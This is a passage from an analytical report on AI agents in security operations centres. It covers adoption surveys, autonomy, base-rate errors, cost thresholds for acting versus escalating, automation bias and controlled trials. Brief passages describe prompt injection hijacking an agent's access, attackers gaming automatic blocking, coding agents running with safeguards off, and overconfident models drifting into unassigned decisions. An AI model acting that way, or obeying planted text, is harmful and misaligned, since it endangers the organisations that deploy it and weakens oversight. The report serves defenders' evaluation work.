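| Kohgadai, August 2026 | Seller of AI for SOCs | 250 leaders and practitioners | AI running in the SOC | 40% |
| Gurucul, from BetaNews | Seller of security software | Over 700 security leaders | Deploying, piloting or evaluating AI tools | 87% |
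| | | | AI across core detection and response | 31% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Several results in the table agree more closely than they appear to. Three surveys that asked about any use of AI, or of generative AI, found that 77% to 79% used it. The World Economic Forum's *Empowering Defenders* (2026) also gives 77% for organisations that use AI in cybersecurity. In surveys that allow a stricter count, only of AI that is part of the SOC's regular work, the share falls to between 31% and 36%. The respondents and wording differ, so some of this agreement is luck, but the share drops by more than half between the two counts in three separate surveys (Crowley, Bromiley and Gurucul).

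Counting generative AI as agents distorts the figures for agents more than anything else does. Gartner's analysts separate the two and get 1% to 5%, while Darktrace let its respondents draw the distinction themselves and got 67%. No other difference between the surveys comes close to explaining that gap.

Strike48's 36% also counts organisations with a single use case, however little the agent does. Counting plans can raise the total further, because it can include teams that have bought nothing. The Information Systems Security Association and the research firm Omdia reported that 83% of organisations are "using or planning to adopt" AI for cybersecurity, according to Tarre's *AI adoption rises as cybersecurity staff feel squeezed* (2026).

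Executives often describe their organisations differently from the people who handle the alerts. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of CISOs and 9% of threat analysts said AI could act independently in their SOC, while 5% of CISOs and 27% of threat analysts said it only makes recommendations. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 professionals by the security company Exabeam, 71% of executives and 22% of analysts believed that AI had significantly improved their teams' productivity, according to Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*.

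The CISOs and the analysts in these surveys mostly worked for different employers, so part of the gap between their answers may be a difference between companies. An executive may also know of an agent that another team runs, which an analyst could miss despite using the tools every day. Bromiley asked a separate group of 57 senior leaders some of the same questions and found little gap in use, with 76% of the leaders reporting active use of AI, against 78% of practitioners. Only one leader called AI mission-critical, compared with 11% of the practitioners who use it. The choice of respondents probably shifts a result by several points, much less than the choice of definition does.

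How a survey recruits its respondents matters more. All 536 of Bromiley's respondents said their organisation was already implementing AI or planning to (the 4% with no plans for it in security presumably use it elsewhere in the business). If one organisation in five had no interest in AI and the survey left those organisations out, the true share of users would be 62% rather than 78%. Differences in recruitment may also help explain why, for 2025, the SANS Institute's AI survey found 50% of organisations using AI in security while ISC2's workforce study found 28% with AI tools integrated, although ISC2 also used a stricter criterion.

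In *Results Are in*, a report for Omdia, Gruber and Marsh (2026) call the adoption of agentic AI in security operations "rampant". Their 385 respondents evaluate, buy or manage security operations products in the United States and Canada. People shopping for such products hear more about agents than colleagues who aren't. ISC2 was more selective still in May 2026, surveying only professionals who already use AI in their work. That sample suits a study of how AI changes jobs, but it can't provide an adoption rate.

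Adoption also varies with the employer's size and industry. In ISC2's survey of July 2025, 37% of respondents at organisations with more than 10,000 employees had AI tools in operation, against 20% at those with fewer than 100. But the figure was 33% at organisations with 100 to 499 employees and 20% at those with 500 to 2,499. With 436 respondents split into five groups, some of this variation will be noise. By industry, adoption ranged from 16% in the public sector to 38% in industrial companies. Strike48 surveyed no small companies, which probably raised its figure.

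Surveys by sellers of agents don't report the highest adoption, as they would be expected to if the sellers simply inflated it. Strike48's 36% and Prophet Security's 40% are moderate, and the highest figure for any use of AI comes from the SANS Institute, which sells training. Commercial interest shows more clearly in the headlines. Flare describes the 45% of threat intelligence programmes that use AI under the heading "AI Has Crossed from Experiment to Operations", although most of the programmes surveyed don't use it. Strike48 led with distrust of agents, which is the problem it offers to solve.

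The bodies that don't sell agents also have interests. ISC2 promotes certification and the SANS Institute sells courses, and both conclude that security staff need more training to work with AI. Sponsors also pay for the SANS surveys. The SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors for its AI survey, including Google and Microsoft, whose tools are among those that respondents use most. Bromiley, who wrote the report, works for Prophet Security. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they leave ISC2's workforce study as the best single estimate of AI use in security for 2025, because it has a large sample and ISC2 doesn't sell agents.

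### How many let AI act alone

The surveys' results are much closer on autonomy than on adoption. Darktrace found that 14% of respondents let AI act in the SOC without human involvement, including taking some steps to fix problems. Another 70% let it act after human approval, 13% use it only for recommendations, and 2% give it no role in decisions. In Bromiley's survey, 7% of the organisations that use AI called their deployment fully autonomous, which is about 5% of all respondents. Strike48's figure is higher, at 22%, but it counts leaders who are ready to automate, and only for the simplest Level 1 tasks.

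These three figures measure different levels of autonomy, and Darktrace's "some remediation actions" could mean no more than quarantining a suspicious email. The figures may also include scripted automation, since 84% of Darktrace's respondents said that AI can take action in their SOC, alone or with approval, but only 67% said they had agentic AI.

Even so, every result is below a quarter, regardless of who paid for the survey or how it defined AI. Defenders now commonly use AI but rarely let it act without a person's approval. Darktrace's figures suggest that "reluctant", the word in Palmer's headline, fairly describes how defenders feel about AI acting unsupervised, but not how they feel about AI in general.

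### Whether adoption is rising

Use of AI in general has risen quickly. The SANS Institute's AI survey is the clearest evidence, because it measured use in both 2025 and 2026. Active use rose from 50% to 78%, and the share with no plans to use AI fell from 9% to 4%. A different mix of respondents could account for some of the increase, but 28 points is far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. More than half of all users are still experimenting or in early production.

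No comparable series exists for agents. Gartner's estimate for stand-alone SOC agents was 1% to 5% in 2026, and TechIntelPro gives the same range for 2025. Adoption could still have risen from 1% to 5% within that range. TechIntelPro's account also needs some caution, because it disagrees with Dropzone AI about where Gartner placed these agents on its 2025 chart. SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (2025) notes that threat intelligence teams were "increasingly integrating AI and automation", which suggests growth but doesn't separate agents from other tools. Darktrace and Prophet Security have both repeated their surveys, so they may soon be able to show a trend.

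Respondents' stated plans are a poor substitute. In Gartner's 2025 survey, 42% of leaders were piloting or using AI agents, and another 46% planned to start within a year. If they all had, 88% would be piloting or using agents by now. Strike48 found that 36% had agents in production and 46% were still researching or evaluating them, while Flashpoint found that 45% had agents in production or pilots. The surveys covered different populations, but a shortfall that large suggests that many plans slipped, or that the 2025 respondents were counting assistants as agents.

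Crowley documents the same gap between plans and adoption for cloud-based services. In the 2026 sample, 24% of SOCs use these services and 34% expect to within 12 months. For three years running, more respondents have planned such a move than have made it. The 35% of Flashpoint's respondents with plans for agents is therefore probably an overestimate of how many will adopt them.

Teams can also drop AI tools after adopting them. Kohgadai reports that 46% of the teams that built their own AI tools for the SOC have since scrapped or replaced them. Of these, only the teams that bought a replacement still count as users, so a yearly adoption rate can stay level while many organisations start using AI and others stop.

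### Why surveys can't judge the caution

An adoption rate does not show whether agents are excellent or dangerous. A team that tested an agent for three months and found it closing alerts about real attacks would answer "no" to the question about production use, and so would a team that never tried one. The first team has good grounds for its answer, while the second may be missing a useful tool.

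In ISC2's July 2025 survey, 70% of respondents whose teams used AI security tools reported positive results for their team's effectiveness. According to Kohgadai, 72% of teams that run AI in their SOC say it has cut investigation time by at least a quarter. Both figures reflect the judgements of people who chose the tools and kept them, and exclude teams that dropped theirs, so they don't settle whether the tools work. Shorter investigations are an improvement only if they reach the right answer, and an agent can shorten them by wrongly dismissing alerts.

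Most respondents couldn't report the AI's error rate if a survey asked for it. Bromiley found that only 25% of practitioners track recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches, and 17% formally track its false-positive rate. The most common measure of success, at 45%, was time and money saved. That measure doesn't reflect a missed attack until somebody discovers the intruder by other means. To find out how often an agent misses attacks, somebody has to test it on alerts whose true cause is already known.

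## Why defenders hold back, and when letting an agent act alone makes sense

Some of the reasons defenders give for holding back apply to any AI agent, even one that only looks things up. It may leak sensitive data, run up an unexpected bill or save no time. The fear of a wrong decision matters most when an agent can act on its own conclusions.

### The reasons defenders give

Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) of 100 security leaders found that 52% didn't trust agents' output enough to let them act autonomously, and that 64% had at least three concerns. The most common were that an agent would do something unintended or harmful (71%), that it would hallucinate (present false statements as fact) or give wrong answers (69%), and that it would act on incomplete or incorrect data (57%). A sample of 100 is too small to show which of the first two concerns is more common, and the share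 of all such leaders who don't trust agents enough to let them act alone could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

Interviews give a better idea of the reasons for these answers. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most worked in Europe, and all had used language models, because the researchers excluded anyone who hadn't. The interviews covered chatbots as well as agents. They are good evidence of how people who know these tools think about them, but they don't explain why other teams have never tried one.

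The Flashpoint respondent who preferred a slow agent to a confidently wrong one had a practical point, because a slow agent leaves the alert open for a colleague to pick up, while a wrong verdict can close it so that nobody looks again. Analysts can't judge a verdict by its tone, since a language model can write a false explanation as fluently as a true one. Sellers respond by having the agent show its reasoning and cite its evidence, which many of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed also wanted. But one analyst warned that the citations aren't always reliable, and an engineer had noticed that models can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer. A link to the original log record is a better safeguard than an explanation, because the analyst can check it without trusting the model.

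Incomplete data causes a different kind of error. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no information showing that these were routine. In Strike48's survey, 84% of leaders said their tools couldn't reach all their log data, and 65% had seen at least one investigation stall for that reason. Human analysts work with the same gaps, but they often know where the gaps are and can call whoever runs the backups.

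About half of the interviewees blamed wrong outputs on this lack of context more than on the models. Thurner and colleagues caution that security experts may misjudge why a language model fails. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents, such as a list of scheduled jobs, and gives them to the model before it answers. It came up in almost every interview, but only one participant mentioned using it. Strike48 recommends giving agents access to all of an organisation's data, which its own product offers.

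Wider access also increases the amount of sensitive data an agent can expose. Security logs can contain patient records, financial transactions and details of a customer's weak points, and an agent that runs on an outside company's model sends some of this data to that company. All but one of the interviewees distrusted the companies that provide the models. Almost all of them thought running a model on the organisation's own machines would easily reduce the risk, but 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their SOCs. Local hosting also doesn't prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. An attacker who takes over an agent this way gets whatever access the agent has. Several interviewees raised this danger without being asked.

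Palmer also mentions auditability and regulation. A SOC has to be able to explain afterwards why it locked an account or ignored an alert. One chief information security officer asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the manager, the officer or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. The officer said that customers whose files had been encrypted by ransomware would want accountability. The European interviewees contradicted one another about the law. One believed that no regulations applied, while another considered them "showstoppers", especially for automation. The Americans were much less worried. This looks more like uncertainty about the rules than a known legal obstacle.

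Strike48 proposes full audit trails and "deterministic logic", which always gives the same output for the same input. An audit trail is useful, but only after the event. Determinism is harder to deliver, because language models often give different answers to the same question. It also wouldn't make the agent correct, since a perfectly repeatable agent that wrongly flagged the backups once would flag them every night.

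A lack of skills may also hold defenders back. A security engineer in the study by Thurner and colleagues used language models daily but admitted to not fully understanding them. In Darktrace's survey, lack of knowledge about AI ranked first among eight obstacles to defending against AI-powered attacks, but the ranking means little because the average scores ranged only from 2.95 to 3.26 out of 5.

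Many interviewees were very willing to adopt language models despite their doubts, because they felt pressure from competitors and from attackers who use AI. They were happiest to hand over reports and summaries of threat intelligence, and most wanted the models to help with triage rather than take it over. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which analysts similarly preferred to build trust gradually by delegating low-risk tasks first.

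### Cost and value

Two of the barriers in Flashpoint's survey, unpredictable costs and unproven value, are connected. The costs are hard to predict because of how agents work.

Companies that provide language models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. At each step, an agent typically sends the model everything it has gathered so far, so the buyer pays for the early material again every time. As an invented example, suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $3. A five-step investigation then uses 30,000 tokens and costs 9 cents. A 40-step investigation uses 1.64 million tokens and costs $4.92, about 55 times as much for eight times the steps. Many providers discount repeated text, which narrows the difference. But the agent chooses its own steps, so the buyer can't know in advance how many alerts will lead to long investigations.

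The number of alerts can also change suddenly. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), an industry article, reports that alerts set off by companies' own AI tools rose by 685% between February and June 2026. A programmer's coding agent can trigger one, for example, by reading a file of passwords during legitimate work. These alerts were still only 0.43% of the 16.9 million in the data, so they would have added little to anyone's bill so far. But a badly written detection rule can flood a SOC with alerts in an afternoon.

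Adopters can limit costs by choosing which work goes to an expensive model. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) recommends deciding where a costly frontier model is justified and where a cheaper model with downloadable weights will do. Recorded Future advises security chiefs to track how many tokens their agents consume and what they get in return. Cheap conventional detectors can do most of the filtering first. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the defences of a very large company and put the computing cost of its detectors at under $0.0003 per million events. The paper recommends sending the most dangerous of the remaining alerts straight to analysts and using a language model only for the others.

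Whether an agent is worth its cost depends on how much work it leaves for people. If an analyst costs $40 an hour, again an invented figure, ten minutes of triage costs $6.67, which is more than the 40-step investigation. But if the analyst spends eight minutes checking the agent's work, the agent saves only two minutes, or $1.33, and the 40-step investigation costs more than it saves. A demonstration on examples the seller chose won't show how long checking will take, because that depends on how often the agent errs on the buyer's own alerts. That may be why the leaders in Strike48's survey most often said that proven results, including tests on their own data, would persuade them to evaluate a product seriously.

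### Why most of an agent's flags can be wrong

Defenders have a firmer reason to fear wrong decisions than a general distrust of machines. Real attacks are so rare among alerts that even an accurate agent is wrong about most of the alerts it flags.

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts and 10 of them come from real attacks. An agent catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts.

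| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags it | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Agent dismisses it | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged alert is a real attack is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags:

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

The other 91% are false positives. Most people expect an agent with these error rates to be right far more often when it flags an alert, because they overlook how few of the alerts are real attacks. Statisticians call that share the base rate, and the mistake of overlooking it the base-rate fallacy. For half of the flags to be right, the agent could wrongly flag only about one harmless alert in a thousand.

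The problem is much older than AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small office network that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention. No experiments had yet tested this with security staff, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships.

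An agent today usually has an easier job than Axelsson's detector, because it works on alerts that other software has already filtered. Sophos's filters, for instance, left fewer than 50 serious alerts per organisation over two weeks. If 5 of 50 alerts were real attacks (an invented number), 91% of the same agent's flags would be correct, instead of 9%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because harmless alerts that get through strict filtering look more like attacks than those removed, so the agent would probably misjudge more than 1% of them. A buyer therefore can't learn much from a seller's accuracy figure without knowing what kind of alerts the seller tested and what share were real.

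An agent's accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct flag. Of the roughly 73,000 AI-related alerts in The Hacker News' data, about 15 (0.02%) were real attacks. Another 5.8% were genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards switched off, and 94.1% were noise. For an agent with the error rates above, only 2% of flags would be correct if it were looking just for attacks, but about 85% would be if it were looking for risks as well. A SOC could reasonably use that agent as an adviser but not let it lock accounts.

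The table is more favourable to triage. The agent reduces 10,000 alerts to 109 for people to read and misses 0.5 attacks on average. A SOC that leaves two thirds of its alerts unread may well miss more. Low base rates are therefore a much stronger argument against automatic containment than against automatic sorting. However, the 95% detection rate is only an assumption, and a generous one compared with Canale's simulation, where a language model used as a filter dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks it saw.

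Most of the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This is sensible up to a point, because a missed attack usually does more harm than a wasted investigation. But if a more cautious agent caught all 10 attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless alerts, people would have to check about 310 flags instead of 109, and only 3% of those would be real attacks. Catching the extra half an attack would be worth it only if the analysts kept reading the flags carefully.

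### When acting beats asking

An agent that is usually wrong can still be right to act. What matters is how much each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the chance that the attack is real, *D* the damage an attacker would do while the agent waits for a person, and *B* the cost of acting against harmless activity. Waiting costs *q* × *D* on average, since the delay does damage only if there is an attack. Acting at once costs (1 − *q*) × *B* on average, since it does harm only if there isn't. The agent should act without approval when

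*q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *B*

which is the same as *q* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *D*). The formula assumes that the person would always make the right decision, and that the action works.

The following table applies it to two containment actions. All the money figures are invented, and *q* is the 9% from the base-rate example.

| | Block an outside address | Shut down a payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Damage while waiting (*D*) | $5,000 | $20,000 |
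| Cost of a mistaken action (*B*) | $50 | $200,000 |
| Act alone if *q* is above | 1% | 91% |
| Average cost of waiting at *q* = 9% | $450 | $1,800 |
| Average cost of acting at *q* = 9% | $45.50 | $182,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Block | Ask |

The agent should block the address even though it will be wrong ten times out of eleven. A mistaken block inconveniences somebody until an administrator lifts it, while a missed attacker may copy files for half an hour. But the agent should wait before shutting down the payment server, because even at 80% certainty, an immediate shutdown would cost $40,000 on average, compared with $16,000 for waiting.

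Two analysts in Thurner and colleagues' study disagreed about automated response, and the formula helps to explain why. One considered it too risky. The other thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can simply unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That is true of most employees' accounts, but a service account may run the company's payroll, and locking it at the wrong moment could be very expensive. Both analysts could be right about the accounts they had in mind, so an organisation that gives an agent the same authority over all account lockouts would set the wrong level for some accounts.

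*D* also depends on how long a person takes to answer. If an analyst is on duty and replies in five minutes, the attacker has little time. At 3 a.m. in a SOC with no night shift, the wait may be five hours, so the same agent might reasonably ask for approval during the day and act alone at night. Faster attacks also raise *D*. If the intruder on the payment server were about to encrypt the company's whole network and waiting would cost $2 million, the threshold would fall from 91% to 9%.

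Besides acting or asking, an agent can look for more evidence. One more query may take seconds and move *q* from 9% to nearly zero or to 90%. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulates industrial software that has to decide whether an odd sensor reading means a worn part, bad weather or an attack. Across 144 combinations of costs and attack rates, waiting six hours before deciding had the lowest cost in 113. But the simulation assigned no cost to the wait itself. Deciding at once would have been better if an attack did more than 0.4% to 0.8% of its full damage in each extra hour. The study itself calls that threshold low, and an intruder who is copying files would easily exceed it.

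Each request for approval also takes some of an analyst's time, which costs *L*. The agent should therefore act alone when (1 − *q*) × *B* is less than *q* × *D* + *L*. A few dollars of an analyst's time make no difference for a payment server, but they can change the decision for small jobs such as closing a harmless ticket. If waiting does no damage, the agent should act alone when *q* is above 1 − *L* ÷ *B*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for automation in general, and proves that it minimises cost if the model's estimate of its own accuracy is correct.

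That estimate is often wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on four main tasks with known human decisions, such as approving loans and moderating comments. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed greatly in how readily they asked for help. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when its answers had about a 53% chance of being right, while for the smaller GPT-5-nano the figure was 91%. None of the tasks concerned security, and today's best models are considerably stronger, so the exact figures may not carry over. But a buyer still can't infer an agent's threshold from its size or its maker.

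Instructions can help a model choose between acting and asking. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, and gave it more time to reason, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. They also trained a small model to work out the expected loss step by step, after which it chose correctly almost every time, even on a task it hadn't trained on. But each scenario included the prediction's likely accuracy. Without that information, the trained model made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%.

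A SOC therefore shouldn't take *q* from the agent's own stated confidence. It can estimate *q* from records of what happened to earlier flags of the same type, though few SOCs keep them. It can also enforce the threshold outside the model. In Canale's design, a fixed policy lets the language model close an alert only if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and other software has scored the risk below 0.9. An attacker who tricks the model into a false verdict still has to meet the second condition.

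The formula treats every mistake as separate, which can be misleading. An agent that misunderstands the backups will do so on every server at once. Blocking one shared internet address can cut off thousands of harmless websites, so *B* is occasionally far above $50. An attacker who knows that an agent blocks addresses without asking could also fake suspicious traffic from a supplier to get the supplier cut off. Simple limits reduce these dangers. A SOC can cap the number of blocks per hour, make each block expire automatically, and list the addresses and servers that an agent may never touch.

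### Whether the person catches the mistake

Human approval is the standard answer to all these risks, but it prevents only the mistakes that the person notices. If an analyst refuses a fraction *c* of the agent's wrong proposals, approval saves *c* × (1 − *q*) × *B* instead of the full amount, and the agent should act alone when

*q* × *D* > *c* × (1 − *q*) × *B*

With *c* at 20%, the threshold for shutting down the payment server falls from 91% to 67% because asking the analyst has become less useful, not because the agent has become safer. At *q* = 9%, each proposed shutdown would still cost about $146,000 on average, because the analyst would approve most of the mistaken ones. With such an approver, it is better to stop the agent from proposing shutdowns on weak evidence.

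A value as low as 20% is plausible because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%.

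People follow a machine's wrong advice and miss problems it didn't flag, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as errors of commission and omission. Human approval doesn't protect against errors of omission, since an agent that dismisses an alert usually proposes nothing to approve. Both kinds of error seem to come from a lack of attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010, from studies in aviation, medicine and the military, that people who monitor a machine direct their limited attention elsewhere.

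Effort can also affect whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If the 10,000 alerts in the base-rate example arrived in one day, a single analyst on an eight-hour shift would have just over four minutes to check each of the 109 flags, but could approve each one with a click.

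Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine used paid online workers who were doing unfamiliar tasks and had little reason to be careful. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and three others that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, after adjusting for differences such as age and attitudes to AI.

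SOC analysts are experts doing their own jobs, so they may resist bad advice better than the online workers did. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes analysts in a working SOC who distrusted an AI companion's reports until they could check its lookups against screenshots. However, they were using the tool at their own risk, without management's approval, which would make anyone careful.

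The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed were less sure of themselves. Almost all rated over-reliance the highest of the five risks they assessed, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. They blamed fatigue, time pressure, inexperience and feeling less responsible when a machine is involved in the decision. One manager warned that people could skip a review because the tool has been working well, and keep skipping it until the model is making decisions that nobody assigned to it.

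To the people involved, such a decline would look much like the successful introduction of an agent. In a simulated SOC, Mohsin and colleagues had people review every alert that an agent called CyberAlly flagged. As it proved accurate, they moved to supervising its routine classifications, and by the final scenario it managed most routine work by itself. The analysts came to trust it, which is also how the manager's scenario begins. The two cases should differ in whether somebody measured the agent's errors and then decided to relax the checks.

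The design of the approval step can help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation. For a SOC, this favours showing analysts the login records before the agent's verdict. Deciding first takes longer, so it suits decisions about the payment server better than routine address blocks. In the same research, explanations helped when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the whole task, but otherwise they could increase over-reliance. There is little research on how such designs affect security staff. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that few studies examine how displays of trust and confidence influence analysts' decisions. A SOC can estimate its own *c* by slipping proposals that it knows to be wrong into the approval queue and counting how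 many the analysts refuse.

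## What controlled tests show about accuracy and speed

Researchers have tested AI for defenders through trials and benchmarks. In a trial, they give the same work to analysts with and without AI and compare the results. In a benchmark, a model works alone on tasks with known answers. Companies that sell the AI ran or supported all the trials described here, and most of the benchmark scores are for models that newer ones have surpassed.

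### How much analysts gain from an assistant

Microsoft ran the earliest of these trials on Copilot for Security, a generative AI assistant in its security software. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, gave a random half of 147 security professionals access to it. The test environment simulated two attacks, one using ransomware and one using a hijacked mailbox for fraud. Participants analysed the attackers' scripts, answered questions about the incident, chose a response and wrote a summary.

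The professionals with Copilot scored 9.74 out of 15 on the multiple-choice questions, 7% higher than the control group's 9.07. The researchers estimated that the Copilot group also took about 23% less time than the control group would have needed for the same accuracy. But the Copilot group was 26% slower at choosing a response, the shortest task. Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open, and on a short task that delay can cancel out the time it saves.

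A language model graded the written summaries by counting how many of 15 key facts each one contained. Copilot users averaged 6.95 facts and the control group 4.67. The researchers' grading instructions didn't include checking for unsupported statements, so invented details did not lower a summary's score.

Copilot helped beginners more than it helped professionals. In a separate round with 149 novices, it raised scores by 35%, to 9.67 out of 15. Professionals without Copilot scored lower than that, though the questions may have differed between the rounds. Microsoft (2024), a set of slides, reports a 44% increase for the novices. Edelman and colleagues changed their rules for excluding careless participants after a first draft, which may explain the difference.

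The novices believed Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but they finished only 5 minutes sooner than the control group. Some people in the control group gave up or guessed, so the real saving was probably more than 5 minutes. Even so, the gap is a reason to be careful with surveys, such as Prophet Security's, that ask users how much time AI saves them.

In July and August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a not-for-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work to investigate alerts by hand or with Dropzone AI's agent. Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, but the Alliance says members have no influence on the content of its research. Each participant handled two alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security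 Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the group working by hand used Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel, which are ordinary tools for this work.

Participants with the agent were 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. The gain in accuracy is harder to establish. The Alliance announced gains of 22% and 29%, but Virtualization Review reports accuracy of 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second, gains of only 13% and 5%. Dropzone AI's page about the study, *Beyond the Hype*, describes the Alliance's figures as accuracy "in identifying required actions", so they may measure a different part of the answer. If Virtualization Review's percentages are shares of participants who answered correctly, and the two groups were about equal in size, chance could easily explain the 4-point gap on the second alert.

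The researchers also scored how complete each investigation was. Completeness fell from the first alert to the second by 29% among people working by hand and by 16% among those with the agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the publication page for the study, credits the agent with maintaining quality "even under fatigue". But two alerts are probably too few to test fatigue, and the second may have been harder to document.

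It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from AI and how much from having a clear procedure. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, cites several studies in which explicit investigation steps and modest process changes improved analysts' work. A control group with a good checklist might have closed part of the gap.

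Microsoft has run similar trials with administrators, who manage accounts and devices rather than investigate attacks. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, tested the Copilot assistant on tasks such as working out why someone can't sign in. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested an agent that helps manage the rules on who may log in to what.

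| Trial | Participants | Tool | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 147 security professionals | Assistant | 23% less time | 7% higher |
| Edelman and colleagues | 149 novices | Assistant | 26% less time | 35% higher |
| Bono and Xu | IT administrators | Assistant | 30% less time | 35% higher |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people with varying SOC experience | Agent | 45% and 61% faster | 13% and 5% higher, or 22% and 29% |
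| Bono and colleagues | 162 identity administrators | Agent | 43% less time | 48% higher |

The AI groups did better in every row, and random assignment makes it unlikely that they were just better analysts. The size of the gain is less certain, because the sellers had an interest in choosing tasks that suited their tools. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks won't match Copilot's abilities as closely as theirs did.

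### What happens when the agent is wrong

Only one of the trials deliberately included mistakes in the agent's advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 outside security analysts to sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files). Microsoft's agent labels each email as malicious or not and adds a short explanation.

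Bono, who works for Microsoft, divided the analysts at random into three groups. Fifty-two worked without AI on emails in random order. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and received its flagged emails first. The remaining 59 received emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had set it.

Each analyst sorted 25 emails from a collection of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono changed some of its verdicts and added plausible explanations for them. Each analyst's set included one attack wrongly marked as harmless and one harmless email wrongly marked as malicious. The agent therefore appeared to catch four out of five attacks, about the rate Microsoft had measured on larger samples.

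Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. Nobody in the trial actually worked that fast. The analysts read all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if they had read only the flagged ones. Reading the whole queue took about 50 minutes with the agent and 57 without it, a difference that could be chance. (The paper labels its times per email as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.)

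Most of the calculated gain comes from the analyst opening fewer emails. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so an analyst without the agent opens eight or nine for every malicious one, while an analyst with a perfect agent opens only one. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this reduction and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The figure of 6.5 assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it falls to 5.0 with the 80% accuracy Microsoft measured on larger samples.

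The agent's planted mistakes had a larger effect when they cleared an attack than when they flagged a harmless email. Analysts without AI missed 17% of the attacks that the agent wrongly cleared, while those who saw its verdict missed 46%. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of analysts who saw the verdict agreed, but 48% of those who hadn't seen it also called the email malicious. Most of these false alarms were therefore errors that analysts would have made anyway. The payment scheme may have encouraged them, because correctly identifying an attack earned four points and correctly identifying a harmless email earned one. With that scoring, calling an email malicious earned more points on average whenever the chance that it was an attack was above 20%.

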